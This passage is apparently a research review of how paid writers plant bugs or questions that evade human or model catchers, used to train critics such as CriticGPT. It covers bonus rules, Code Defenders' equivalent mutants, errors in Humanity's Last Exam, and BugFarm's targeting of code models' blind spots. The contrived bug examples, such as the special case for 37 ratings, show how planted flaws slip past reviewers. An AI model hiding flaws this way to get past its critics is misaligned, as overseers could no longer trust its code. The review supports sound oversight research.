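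The table below compares the rules that paid for difficulty. Its last column gives the bonus as a share of the most a worker could earn for one task.

| Project | Whom the writer tries to fool or slow down | What fairness requires | Largest bonus as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | A model | Nothing, for the bonus | 50% |
| Bitton and colleagues | A model | Three people average at least 80% | 89% |
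| Pang and colleagues | Most of five hurried readers | Most careful readers agree with the writer and find the question clear | 49% |
| Eisenschlos and colleagues | A voter | The same voter answers correctly | Points only |

### Fooling a model, a hurried person or a careful person

A model is the cheapest catcher and gives an answer at once, but writers learn its weaknesses. Kaushik and colleagues could measure this because they randomly assigned workers to write either against a model or without one. In equally large sets of questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that had fooled BERT, one of the study's two models. Part of this difference is selection, since BERT was probably good at finding dates and so fewer questions about dates fooled it. But the number was still only 103 in a random sample of all the questions written against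 BERT, whether or not they fooled it, so workers had apparently begun to avoid asking about dates.

Only the workers who competed against a model received the bonus, so the study cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of seeing the model's answers.

WinoGAViL's fairness condition did not prevent this kind of adaptation. One writer admitted to sometimes dropping a good cue for a "performance" cue, such as "male", "female" or a part of the face, that people would generally find easy and the model would almost certainly get wrong. These cues met every condition for the bonus, but the writer did not consider them creative or interesting. However, the project allowed only one attempt at each puzzle, which stopped writers from adjusting a cue until the model failed.

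The model also has to be about as good as the task requires. Pang and colleagues decided against using one because models did so badly on long passages that writers would have learned very little from fooling them. A strong model can be discouraging, as one WinoGAViL writer found when CLIP guessed nearly all of their associations. OpenAI's one-in-three rule made its model easier to beat because a single miss was enough.

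Testing errors on hurried people costs more than testing them on models, but writers can imagine what another person would overlook. In QuALITY, questions that were hard for people were also harder for models, even though the writers had not been competing against a model. The best system answered 55.4% of all questions correctly, but no system did better than 46.7% on the hard ones. Hurried readers also suit a project that trains critics to help busy raters.

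However, a hurried reader may miss an answer simply because it is in the middle of a long text, just as a reviewer may miss a simple bug in the middle of a long program. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that required the whole passage, and they gave writers feedback on this. They also asked careful readers how much of the passage each question needed. The readers said that at least a third was necessary for 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones. The difference is small, and most questions that skimmers got wrong did not need a broad understanding of the passage.

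Hurried readers also improve with practice. Their accuracy on QuALITY's questions rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. If all questions were equally hard and the readers independent, the chance that most of five readers would miss a question would have fallen from 69% to 35%, and a writer whose work stayed the same would have earned about half as many bonuses. As its catchers improve, a project that uses such a bonus needs to replace them, give them less time or adjust the payment.

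An error that gets past careful people may be very subtle or simply unfair. If the inserter earns a bonus when they miss it, the project can't also use their verdict to show that the error was fair. It needs someone more knowledgeable, as in GPQA, or other proof, such as a test that the altered program fails. Careful people are therefore more useful for confirming that an error can be found than as the people the inserter is paid to fool. *Fool Me Twice* used one voter for both purposes by rewarding the writer for the time between the voter's first look and correct answer.

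A project that plants bugs should expect to spend more on finding out whether a bug deserves a bonus than on the bonus itself. QuALITY's writers cost $2.10 per question, but each question in the finished dataset cost $9.10 after including validation and discarded questions. The careful readers alone needed 50 to 60 minutes for each set of twenty questions.

### Do cash bonuses spoil the work?

One objection to all of these payments is that money changes why people do the work. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (2025) that cash can weaken people's existing interest in a task and lead them to look for shortcuts. They cite an experiment with preschool children who liked to draw. Children who had been promised a reward spent less of their free time drawing afterwards than children who received no reward or an unexpected one, and their drawings were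 slightly worse. Santy and colleagues recommend using external rewards sparingly and see games as a promising way to collect data.

The experiment shows that rewards can do harm, but it involved children drawing for pleasure, and its main result concerns what they did after the reward ended. Contractors who plant bugs are already working for money, so the relevant question is whether adding a bonus to their ordinary pay improves the bugs. Santy and colleagues also cite research in which higher pay led to more effort and better work.

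WinoGAViL offers more direct evidence, though only from five comments that the researchers chose as representative. Three writers said the bonus motivated them, and one said it was too small to matter. The fifth was the writer who switched to performance cues. So the same bonus made some people try harder and led at least one to take a shortcut, but the comments can't show which effect was more common.

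*Fool Me Twice* deliberately avoided cash bonuses because Eisenschlos and colleagues wanted curiosity, competition and fun to motivate players. Some players were paid for taking part, but not for speed or accuracy. Few of the hard claims the researchers examined were faulty. This fits their view, but a simpler explanation is that the game gave writers no points when a voter was wrong, so they had no reason to submit impossible claims. The players were also Google employees, not online workers trying to earn as much as possible in an hour. Nobody ran the same game with cash, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

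People are still tempted to exploit a badly designed rule when they earn points instead of money. Code Defenders players, for example, create equivalent mutants on purpose. An inserter who earns points for every miss has the same reason to plant a contrived bug as one who earns dollars, even if the reason is weaker.

Flat pay removes the reward for contrived errors, but inserters may still look for subtle ones if something else encourages them, such as OpenAI's request that they try each bug on a critic. QuALITY combined several incentives. The average writer earned about 71% of their pay from the fixed fee and the rest from the bonus, and writers received detailed feedback after each round. The researchers excluded a writer from later rounds if fewer than 40% of their questions earned the bonus and fewer than 75% met the two fairness conditions. Two writers were excluded under this rule.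 The prospect of more work may have motivated writers as much as the $1.20 bonus.

Games have a practical disadvantage for a company that needs a steady supply of errors. Santy and colleagues say they know of no game in machine learning that has kept collecting data over the long term. The game *Fool Me Twice* produced about 13,000 claims. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000, including trial runs, to collect more than 150,000 questions in seven months, though many of them never entered the final datasets.

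For a project that already pays contractors, the most promising design is probably a fixed fee for their time plus a modest bonus based on the effort rule from *Fool Me Twice*. With the fee, contractors could afford to spend an hour on a subtle bug, but they would earn no bonus for one that catchers never found. None of these projects tried that combination with cash, so its effect on error quality is unknown.

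## How can anyone show that an inserted bug is real?

The best proof is an input on which the original program does what the user asked and the altered one does not. Anyone can run both versions and see the difference. A person still has to confirm that the user asked for the original program's result and that the difference matters, and people can disagree about both. The payment rules that favour fair errors depend on these judgments being right.

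### What the inserter has to establish

An inserter who claims to have planted a bug is making four claims at once:

- The original was sound at the place where the inserter changed it.
- The edit changes what the program does.
- The new behaviour goes against the user's request.
- The harm is more than trivial.

The missing `+ 1` in the averaging function meets every criterion, because the user wanted an average for every run and the altered version leaves out the last one, which is often the one people need.

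If the original had already skipped the last run, the inserter would only have been describing a natural bug. An edit can also change behaviour without doing any real harm. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* describes a player of the testing game Code Defenders who replaced a one-item list with a different type of list holding the same item. Only a test that inspects the list's type can detect the change. Another player edited a check that a text starts with two hyphens so that it accepted them anywhere in the text. That edit fails only on malformed input, but the researchers considered it a strong and useful mutant because mistakes of this kind can be serious.

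### An edit that changes nothing

Another of the game's programs includes a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```java
private int iMax(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) return a; else return b;
}
```

A player changed `>` to `>=` in a function that returns the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`. Programmers often confuse these two symbols, so the edit looks like a typical bug. When the numbers differ, both versions return the larger one. When they are equal, the original returns `b` and the altered version returns `a`, which is the same number. No input makes the two versions return different results, so the edit is an equivalent change.

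The same edit would matter in a function that returns the name of the player with the higher score, because a tie would then go to the other player. A checker therefore has to read the surrounding code as well as the edit. In another example from the game, a player took the absolute value of an item's position in a list. This edit has no effect. It would turn −1, the position Java gives for a missing item, into 1, but the program has already checked that the item is in the list.

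### An edit that is a bug under only one reading

Suppose a user asks for "a function that counts the days between two dates", and a model answers:

```python
def days_between(start, end):
    return (end - start).days
```

Given 3 March and 5 March, the function returns 2. The inserter adds `+ 1`, so it returns 3, and describes the bug as an off-by-one error that counts both end dates.

If the user is working out a hotel bill, the inserter is right that the change is a bug, because a guest who arrives on the 3rd and leaves on the 5th pays for two nights. If the user is recording holidays, the change fixes the program, because an employee who is away from the 3rd to the 5th has used three days. The request fits both uses. Another inserter could start from an answer that returns 3, delete the `+ 1`, and claim a bug with as much justification.

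One safeguard would be to make inserters quote the words in the request that the new behaviour contradicts. Here they would have nothing to quote. If the user had asked for the number of nights in a hotel stay, they could quote the word "nights" to show that the bug is real.

### Four ways to check, and how each fails

The simplest check is to trust the inserter's own description, but a dishonest inserter can describe a fake bug as easily as a real one, and honest inserters make mistakes. In games on two of the Code Defenders programs, players had to state whether they meant each edit to be detectable or equivalent, meaning that it didn't change the program's behaviour. They were wrong on fewer than 2% of the edits that changed behaviour, but on 20% of the equivalent edits in one program and 42% in the other. The figures for equivalent edits are based on fewer than 200 edits, some of which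 the researchers identified as equivalent by sampling.

A test that passes before the edit and fails after it is much stronger evidence. For the averaging function, the test could require the output [3.0, 5.0, 7.0] for the input [2, 4, 6, 8] and a window of 2. If the test gives the same result every time, it proves that the edit changes behaviour, but not that the user wanted the old behaviour. A test that expects two days between 3 March and 5 March, or one that checks the type of a list, can also pass before the edit and fail after it. If the original code was wrong, a test can even require its mistake. Requiring a test also excludes some serious bugs that are hard to demonstrate in a few lines, such as one that corrupts a file only when two people save it at the same moment.

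A second expert can read the request and judge the harm, but experts also struggle to recognize equivalent changes. The Code Defenders study cites an older experiment in which competent programmers judged altered COBOL programs. They classified 80% of the edits correctly but mistook 12% of the real ones for equivalent and 33% of the equivalent ones for real.

Those error rates are low enough for expert review to help. In the earlier example, the collection had 27 real bugs and 10 fakes that catchers had missed. An expert with the COBOL programmers' error rates would keep about 24 real bugs and 3 fakes, which cuts the fake share from 27% to 12%. Requiring two such experts to agree that a bug is real would cut the fake share to 5% but lose about six real bugs. That assumes the experts err independently, but many of the same edits would probably mislead both. The work is also slow. One team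 needed about 15 minutes for each mutant, and another spent six person-months on 1,230 mutants.

A panel with unlimited time avoids mistakes made in haste, and its members may think of revealing inputs that a single expert would miss. More time does not help when the request leaves out necessary information. For example, five panel members may all count days the same way out of habit, and their agreement would not show what the user meant. A panel also cannot be sure of recognising every equivalent change, however long it works.

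### Why no procedure can always recognise an equivalent change

*CODE DEFENDERS* (Rojas and Fraser, 2016) points out that program equivalence is undecidable in general. This means that no procedure can correctly tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. The usual proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always answer it.

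To see why, suppose that someone had written a function `halts` that always answers correctly. A programmer could then write:

```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` reports that `contrary` stops, `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` reports that `contrary` runs forever, `contrary` stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

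Now suppose that someone had a perfect equivalence checker. Take any program `P` and compare these two functions:

```python
def original():
    return 0

def altered():
    P()
    return 0
```

If `P` stops, both functions return 0, so they are equivalent. If `P` runs forever, `altered` never returns, so they are not equivalent. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program `P` stops. No procedure can do that for every program, so no perfect equivalence checker can exist.

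The proof shows that no procedure works for every pair, but many pairs are easy to decide. If two versions of a program compile to the same machine-readable code, they are equivalent. On the Code Defenders edits, comparing compiled files identified 16.7% of the equivalent ones, and simplifying the files first raised this to 41.5%. When the files differ, the versions may still be equivalent, but a single input on which they behave differently proves that they are not.

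A project that collects bugs can require the inserter to supply an input that reveals the bug, and reject any edit that comes without one. The project then doesn't have to decide the unclear cases. This rule loses some real bugs, but it keeps out edits that don't change the program's behavior.

### How Code Defenders settles disputes

Code Defenders applies this rule when players disagree. In Rojas and Fraser's two-player version, the attacker submits a mutant of a Java class (a self-contained part of a program). The defender answers with a unit test, a short program that runs the class and checks the result.

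The defender earns a point for each mutant that a new test exposes. The attacker earns points when a new mutant survives, one for each test it has withstood. When a defender challenges a suspicious mutant, an equivalence duel begins. The attacker earns a point by writing a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant, or else accepts that the mutant is equivalent. Rojas and Fraser illustrate the scoring with a short game:

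| Round | Attacker | Defender | Result | Score (attacker–defender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submits mutant 1 | Submits test 1 | Test 1 exposes mutant 1 | 0–1 |
| 2 | Submits mutant 2 | Submits test 2 | Mutant 2 survives both tests | 2–1 |
| 3 | Submits mutant 3 | Submits test 3 | Test 3 exposes mutants 2 and 3 | 2–3 |
| 4 | Submits mutant 4 | Claims it is equivalent | Attacker's own test exposes mutant 4 | 3–3 |
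| 5 | Submits mutant 5 | Claims it is equivalent | Attacker accepts the claim | 3–4 |

The penalty for accepting a claim depended on the difficulty level. On the easy level, defenders could see the edit, so the attacker kept any points the mutant had earned and the defender gained one. On the hard level, defenders saw little more than the number of the changed line, and the attacker lost the mutant's points while the defender gained two.

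In the later team version, an attacker cannot submit new mutants during a duel, and always loses the mutant's points if they lose the duel. The game can also start a duel automatically, by default after ten tests have run the changed code without exposing the mutant.

Attackers in the original game could not add branches or loops. Rojas and Fraser set this limit for fairness, to keep out mutants that add irrelevant, hard-to-find behaviour, such as a branch that runs only for one arbitrary value. A duel alone would not remove such a mutant, since an attacker who knows the value can easily write the test. A talk on *Code Defenders* (Rojas, White and colleagues, 2017) gave an example of this cheating, in which someone had added a line to an absolute-value function so that it returned −1 for the input 8273482675. That number is too large for the type of integer the function accepts, so Java would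 refuse to compile the line as shown. A corrected version would never be triggered, so it would not be a real bug.

In a controlled study by Rojas and colleagues, 41 participants wrote stronger tests in the game than in ordinary unit testing, and found the game more fun. In their online study, players' tests covered more of the code and exposed more mutants than tests from two automatic tools, and players' mutants were harder to detect than those from a third tool. Difficulty alone is a weak sign of quality, though, because no test can detect an equivalent mutant.

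The 2024 study of the game measured how many mutants were equivalent, using 18,223 mutants and 11,261 tests that students at the University of Passau had written for ten classes between 2018 and 2022. The tests exposed 91% of the mutants. The researchers compared compiled code and examined 268 of the remaining mutants by hand, and estimated that 5.75% of all the mutants were equivalent. That is about 64% of the mutants that survived every test, so a project that kept only the survivors as its subtlest bugs would collect mostly fakes.

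The duels kept fakes out but also rejected many real bugs. Attackers proved 640 mutants real by writing a test that exposed them. They accepted 1,000 others as equivalent, but 658 of these changed the program's behaviour. In another 334 duels, the attacker's test failed to expose a real mutant. Attackers therefore proved only 39% of the real mutants that defenders challenged in completed duels.

Some students may have conceded just to get back to creating mutants. Contractors with a bonus at stake would have more reason to look for a test, and they could write it while planting the bug, when they still remember how it works. Defenders were also often mistaken. On average across the ten classes, only 27% of the mutants in duels were equivalent, so failing to find a bug was poor evidence that it was fake.

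A duel only compares the mutant with the original class. This is enough in a game where the original is correct by definition. When the original is a model's answer to a user's request, someone must also check that the answer correctly meets the request.

### When the checking was thin

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) shows the risk of rewarding evasion while checking validity only briefly. It describes 2,500 difficult academic questions written by experts in subjects across mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. The project rewarded contributors for questions that leading models failed. Each question came with an official answer, which served the same purpose as an inserter's reference description of a bug.

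The organisers tried the questions on models such as GPT-4o and o1. Scale AI, one of the organisers, says that 13,000 questions then went to human experts and 3,000 were in the first public release. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

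In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

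The organisers ran their own checks and reported an error rate of 18% in a September 2025 revision of their paper. The gap between 18% and 30% may reflect different standards, since a reviewer can treat a disputed answer as wrong, acceptable or unclear. Both rates are high for an exam on which two models' scores can differ by only a few percentage points.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They checked whether each question gave enough information to be answered properly and whether the official answer was correct. They also used the contributor's explanation to check for contradictions. Outside experts judged each question, models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. If a question seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections before the final review.

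The team accepted 668 questions (27% of the exam) without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 (28%) as uncertain, even with this much slower process. The share of wrong answers is lower than these numbers might suggest, because the revisions also dealt with missing assumptions and faulty notation. The uncertain group includes questions in subjects where the team had no reliable way to settle a dispute.

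Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. One would expect this if the original exam had often marked correct answers as wrong. However, the experts had seen the models' attempts, so some corrections may favour answers that models tend to give.

If a question's official answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question is very likely to pass a test of evasion. Careful review is needed to remove such questions, and a few minutes on each was not enough. The audits cannot show how much the rewards contributed to these errors, because nobody collected similar questions without rewards and reviewed them the same way.

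### Flaws that nobody planted

Even when the inserted bug is real, it may not be the only one in the answer. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but both show that answers rated flawless can have serious problems.

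Suppose the model's original averaging function had divided with `//`, which rounds down in Python, instead of `/`. For [1, 2, 3, 4] and a window of 2, it would return [1, 2, 3] instead of [1.5, 2.5, 3.5]. The inserter overlooks this and deletes the `+ 1`, so the function returns [1, 2]. A critic then reports the rounding but not the missing last average. The critic fails when judged against the reference description, although it found a bug that may well matter more to the user. If inserted bugs also had to evade the critic, the inserter would get credit for a subtle bug when the critic may just have reported the more obvious one.

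Natural bugs also distort the count of false alarms. Suppose a critic makes 100 comments, of which 50 identify planted bugs, 20 identify natural bugs and 30 are wrong. A rater who relies only on the reference descriptions would count 50% as false alarms, when the true share is 30%. OpenAI's contractors rated missed and invented problems separately, which can reduce this error, but their ratings still depend on what they notice.

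A natural flaw can interfere with proving that a planted bug is real. A test that expects [1.5, 2.5, 3.5] fails on both the original and the altered function, so it cannot show what the inserter changed. The inserter needs an input that the rounding does not affect, such as [2, 4, 6, 8]. If the original crashes on every input before it reaches the loop, no input can reveal that the `+ 1` was deleted, and the deletion is an equivalent change.

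Showing catchers both versions and asking which is worse avoids part of this problem, because the two versions share the same natural flaws. But critics normally review one answer at a time. A project could instead have someone repair the original before the inserter starts, but this requires another review and makes the code cleaner than what the critic will see in use.

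## Do bugs written to evade detection become trick errors?

Some bugs written to evade detection probably do become trick errors, because writers succeed with any bug the catcher misses, including bugs that nobody would write by accident. OpenAI found that its planted bugs differed from its models' natural errors. It has not published how many of the planted bugs were contrived, or shown that the evasion check caused the difference.

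### Three reasons a catcher misses a bug

A bug can be hard to find because it looks like ordinary code, because spotting it takes rare knowledge, or because someone contrived it. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages star ratings and rounds the result to a whole number, with halves rounded up. The model answers correctly:

```python
import math

def stars(ratings):
    average = sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
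    return math.floor(average + 0.5)
```

An inserter could change the last line to `return math.floor(average)`. For ratings of 4, 5 and 5, which average 4.67, the function would then return 4 instead of 5. People and models both leave out details like the `+ 0.5`, and the altered line looks normal, so a hurried reader may miss the bug.

The inserter could instead write `return round(average)`. Python's `round` sends halves to the nearest even number, so an average of 4.5 becomes 4. A catcher who doesn't know this rule can't find the bug by reading the code. Programmers who don't know the rule make the same mistake by accident, so this bug is natural as well as obscure.

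A contrived version would be `return math.floor(average + 0.5 - (len(ratings) == 37))`. Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the function is correct except for lists of exactly 37 ratings, which get one star too few. The inserter can easily prove the bug is real, since 37 ratings of 5 produce a 4. But nobody would write this line by accident, and a catcher who only runs a few tests will almost certainly miss the bug.

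An evasion condition changes the mix of bugs even if inserters never adapt to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inserters plant 70 ordinary slips, 20 bugs that take rare knowledge and 10 contrived bugs. Each critique independently catches 80% of the slips, 40% of the rare-knowledge bugs and 10% of the contrived ones.

| Kind of bug | Share of planted bugs | Share accepted if at least one of three critiques misses | Share accepted if all three miss |
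|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slip | 70% | 54% | 5% |
| Needs rare knowledge | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Contrived | 10% | 16% | 60% |

OpenAI's one-in-three rule would have a modest effect on this collection, while the stricter rule would leave it full of tricks. But this depends on the critic. If the critic reads every line, it would notice the strange 37 at once, and the rule would remove the trick and keep the misuse of `round`.

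Human readers can push inserters towards natural errors for the same reason. Eisenschlos and colleagues compared the claims from their game, *Fool Me Twice*, with those in FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset written by paid workers. FEVER's false claims include "Tipper Gore was created in 1048" and "Toy Story is incapable of being a film". Phrases such as "incapable of" and "did not" are often signs that a claim is false. The game's claims contained fewer of these signs, because its writers had to slow down human readers, who would reject an absurd claim immediately. The two projects used different writers and instructions, so the need to evade detection may not explain the whole difference.

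### How inserters learn to write tricks

Inserters who see which bugs a project accepts can shift the mix further. They stop planting common errors that the catcher usually finds, just as the question writers who competed against a model began to avoid asking about dates. They also reuse bugs that worked. An inserter whose special case for 37 ratings evaded the critic can add one for 41 names to the next program in a minute, while a new subtle bug might take an hour to think of. Inserters can keep choosing programs that use a library whose bugs the critic often misses, or requests that leave a detail unspecified.

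*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BugFarm, a tool that automates the search for blind spots in code models. BugFarm measures how much weight a model gives to each statement in a program, then prompts a language model to plant bugs in the 10% of statements with the least weight. It discards a bug if the changed statements no longer rank among the least weighted.

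BugFarm's bugs were harder for models to detect, but how much harder depended on the detector's training. A detector trained on one tool's artificial bugs missed 59% of BugFarm's bugs and 42% of those from another tool that did not target blind spots. When the researchers trained the same model on real bugs instead, it missed 68% of BugFarm's bugs and 64% of the other tool's. Much of BugFarm's advantage therefore came from what the first detector had learned, and a project that used a different catcher might have found the same bugs only slightly harder to catch than usual.

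Ibrahimzada and colleagues also asked 97 people to judge 300 edits that had survived the programs' existing tests. Participants found it harder to tell whether an edit was a bug or an equivalent change when it came from BugFarm than when it came from two other tools. But BugFarm supplied 72 of the 143 edits that most judges considered real bugs, so targeting blind spots did not mainly produce edits that weren't bugs. The experiment did not measure whether the bugs resembled natural ones. It also tested only a program that could inspect the catcher directly, while a paid inserter has to learn by trial and error.

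### What OpenAI found about its planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones from ChatGPT's answers to programming tasks. For the natural set, they used answers that had received a low score from a rater who also pointed out a clear problem. Human reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques more often for these answers than for answers with planted bugs. The planted bugs were also more severe on average.

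McAleese and colleagues describe the distributions of planted bugs and natural model errors as "quite different". They do not report how common each type of error was, but they say that some types were rarer among the planted bugs and that CriticGPT learned to leave many of these out of its critiques.

The comparison probably exaggerates how hard the planted bugs were relative to natural ones, because the natural set included only bugs that somebody had already caught. For example, suppose a model makes 100 natural bugs, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each bug in the easier half and a 20% chance of catching each bug in the harder half. The first reviewer would catch about 45 easy bugs and 10 hard ones, and only those 55 would enter the natural set. A second reviewer would catch about 77% of those 55 bugs, but only 55% of the original 100. Planted bugs that reviewers caught 55%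 of the time would therefore look much harder than the natural set, although they were as hard on average as the original 100.

The difference in severity is harder to explain this way. The natural set required a low score and a clear problem, and raters presumably notice severe bugs more easily, so its bugs should have been more severe than typical natural ones. The planted bugs were even more severe. Inserters may have damaged something important so that nobody could dispute that the bug was real.

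Natural errors can also be very hard to find. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used tests to sort ChatGPT's solutions to programming-contest problems into passing and failing ones, so nobody had to notice a bug for it to enter the set. By generating many solutions, they found pairs that contractors struggled to tell apart in 20 minutes without running the code. Contest problems are, however, unlike most requests to ChatGPT.

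None of these comparisons isolates the effect of writing bugs to evade detection. To do that, OpenAI would have needed to compare bugs that contractors checked against a critic with bugs from similar contractors who had no critic. The researchers noticed that the checked bugs were subtler, but subtler bugs could be more natural, more obscure or more contrived.

### Why a hidden edit can still be unnatural

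Small classifiers struggled to recognise OpenAI's tampered code, although McAleese and colleagues had added good and bad code from many other sources to the training data. But the classifiers only had to distinguish altered from unaltered code. A test of naturalness would have required them to distinguish planted bugs from natural ones, preferably including natural bugs that nobody had to catch before they could be used.

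A collection of planted bugs can be unnatural even if every altered program looks normal. For example, half of the planted bugs might misuse `round`, compared with one in a hundred natural bugs. A small classifier that hasn't learned how `round` handles halves wouldn't flag these programs, since many correct programs use it too. The larger classifiers did better, but that may only be because they recognised more of the bugs. A classifier that recognises an ordinary off-by-one error will also correctly label the program as altered.

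### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

Software engineers have studied this question for longer, because they use artificial faults to judge how good a set of tests is. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real faults with faults planted by people and with mutants, which a program generated by making small changes such as replacing `+` with `-`. Ten people had planted the faults in seven small programs, trying to make the faults as realistic as possible. Tests detected the mutants about as often as the real faults, but the planted faults seemed harder to detect.

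People who aim for realism can therefore still produce unusually hard faults. However, all 38 real faults came from one program of about 6,000 lines, while the programs with planted faults had between 137 and 513 lines. Andrews and colleagues generated mutants the same way for all eight programs to have a common basis for comparison, but other differences between the programs may still have affected the result.

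In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared 357 real faults from five larger Java programs with about 230,000 mutants. They considered a real fault coupled to mutants if tests that detect the mutants also detect the fault. This was true of 73% of the faults. Coupling another 10% would have required new or stronger rules for generating mutants, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all.

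Many real faults can have a matching mutant even when most mutants match no known fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Some of the other mutants may resemble real faults that were not among the 144. Coupling measures whether the same tests detect two faults, so it doesn't show that a programmer would make either mistake.

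Realism is still a concern. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few mistakes in algorithms.

Artificial bugs can also be much easier to find than natural ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are programs that try to crash software by running it on huge numbers of varied inputs. The fuzzers found many of the artificial bugs, most of which a tool had inserted, but none of at least 50 known natural bugs in the same programs. In three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of 204 inserted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The two natural bugs they examined closely were at least two functions away from that code.

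The test set-up explains part of the gap. Most of the natural bugs needed a memory checker that the researchers had not switched on, and 17 needed different start-up settings. Years of security testing had also removed many of the easier natural bugs from these programs. Bundt and colleagues therefore compared artificial bugs with natural ones that earlier testing had often missed, while OpenAI compared planted bugs with natural ones that a rater had already caught. This may be one reason the two comparisons reached opposite results. A fair comparison would need natural bugs sampled without regard to how easy they were to find.

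### Keeping planted bugs close to natural ones

A project could set quotas for each type of error, pay for realism, limit repeated tricks, or have inserters imitate logged natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues don't report using any of these remedies. Experiments with automatic tools provide some evidence about learning from logged bugs, but they didn't test the other three remedies.

One of the tools in Ibrahimzada and colleagues' comparison, LEAM, learned to imitate real bugs that developers had reported. Detectors trained on real bugs caught more of LEAM's bugs than of BugFarm's or the third tool's, with all three code models the researchers used. This could be because LEAM's bugs were more realistic, or just because they were easier to catch. The detectors were also little better than guessing, with accuracies between 49% and 58%.

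*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) uses real bugs to correct the training rather than changing the planted bugs. For errors in which a program uses the wrong variable, the researchers first trained a detector on about 147,000 artificial bugs, then on 626 real ones mixed with a much larger amount of correct code. This worked better than either stage alone or combining them in a single stage. A project with only a few hundred natural bugs could try the same approach, although these detectors handled much simpler errors than a critic does.

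Paid inserters could receive a logged bug and recreate the same mistake in a new program. The main difficulty is that the log contains only bugs that someone found and recorded well enough to use. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and could reproduce and isolate only 357 faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions an earlier team that could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections. Running tests on a random sample of model answers would add natural bugs that reviewers miss, though only for tasks that tests can check.

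With quotas, a project would accept each type of error in proportion to its share of natural errors. Inserters would then compete to evade the critic only within each type, so they could not abandon off-by-one errors in favour of obscure library calls. But two bugs of the same type can still differ greatly, and an inserter could meet a quota for rounding errors with the special case for 37 ratings. A detector that He and colleagues trained on artificial wrong-variable bugs was almost perfect on more bugs made the same way. When they tested it on real wrong-variable bugs instead, the share it found fell by 56%.

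Realism ratings could exclude that case. Reviewers would see a mix of planted and natural bugs and guess which were planted. The inserter would earn a bonus for a bug only if most reviewers thought it was natural. The reviewers would need to know what kinds of mistakes the model makes, since these may differ from those of human programmers. They might also reject bugs that are natural but rare. Whether a fault is realistic is ultimately a subjective judgment, as Andrews and colleagues point out, so a project would need several ratings for each bug.

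A cap would limit how often inserters could use the same trick. Bundt and colleagues' results show why repetition is a problem. Many of their artificial bugs caused a crash only when part of the input matched an arbitrary number stored in the program. In one set of experiments, a fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 bugs, but 655 when the researchers gave it a list of the numbers in each program. Bugs that had seemed very hard became easy once the fuzzer could exploit what they had in common, so finding them is little evidence of its ability to find natural bugs.

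Someone would have to decide when two bugs use the same trick. Rules about the form of the code are easy to get around. For example, Code Defenders' original ban on new branches and loops would not exclude the special case for 37 ratings, which uses neither. Comparing the inserters' reference descriptions would work better, because "fails only for one arbitrary list length" describes the trick however the inserter codes it. The cap would also have to allow for errors common in ordinary code, or it would exclude many off-by-one errors along with the tricks.

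## Do planted bugs make critics better at finding natural ones?

Training on planted bugs probably helps a critic find natural ones, though it helps more with other planted bugs. Most of the evidence comes from CriticGPT, the GPT-4-based critic that OpenAI described in 2024. In language tasks, training on examples that people wrote to fool a model has sometimes improved and sometimes worsened performance on ordinary examples. No published study has measured how requiring planted bugs to evade detection affects a critic's training.

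### How CriticGPT did on natural bugs

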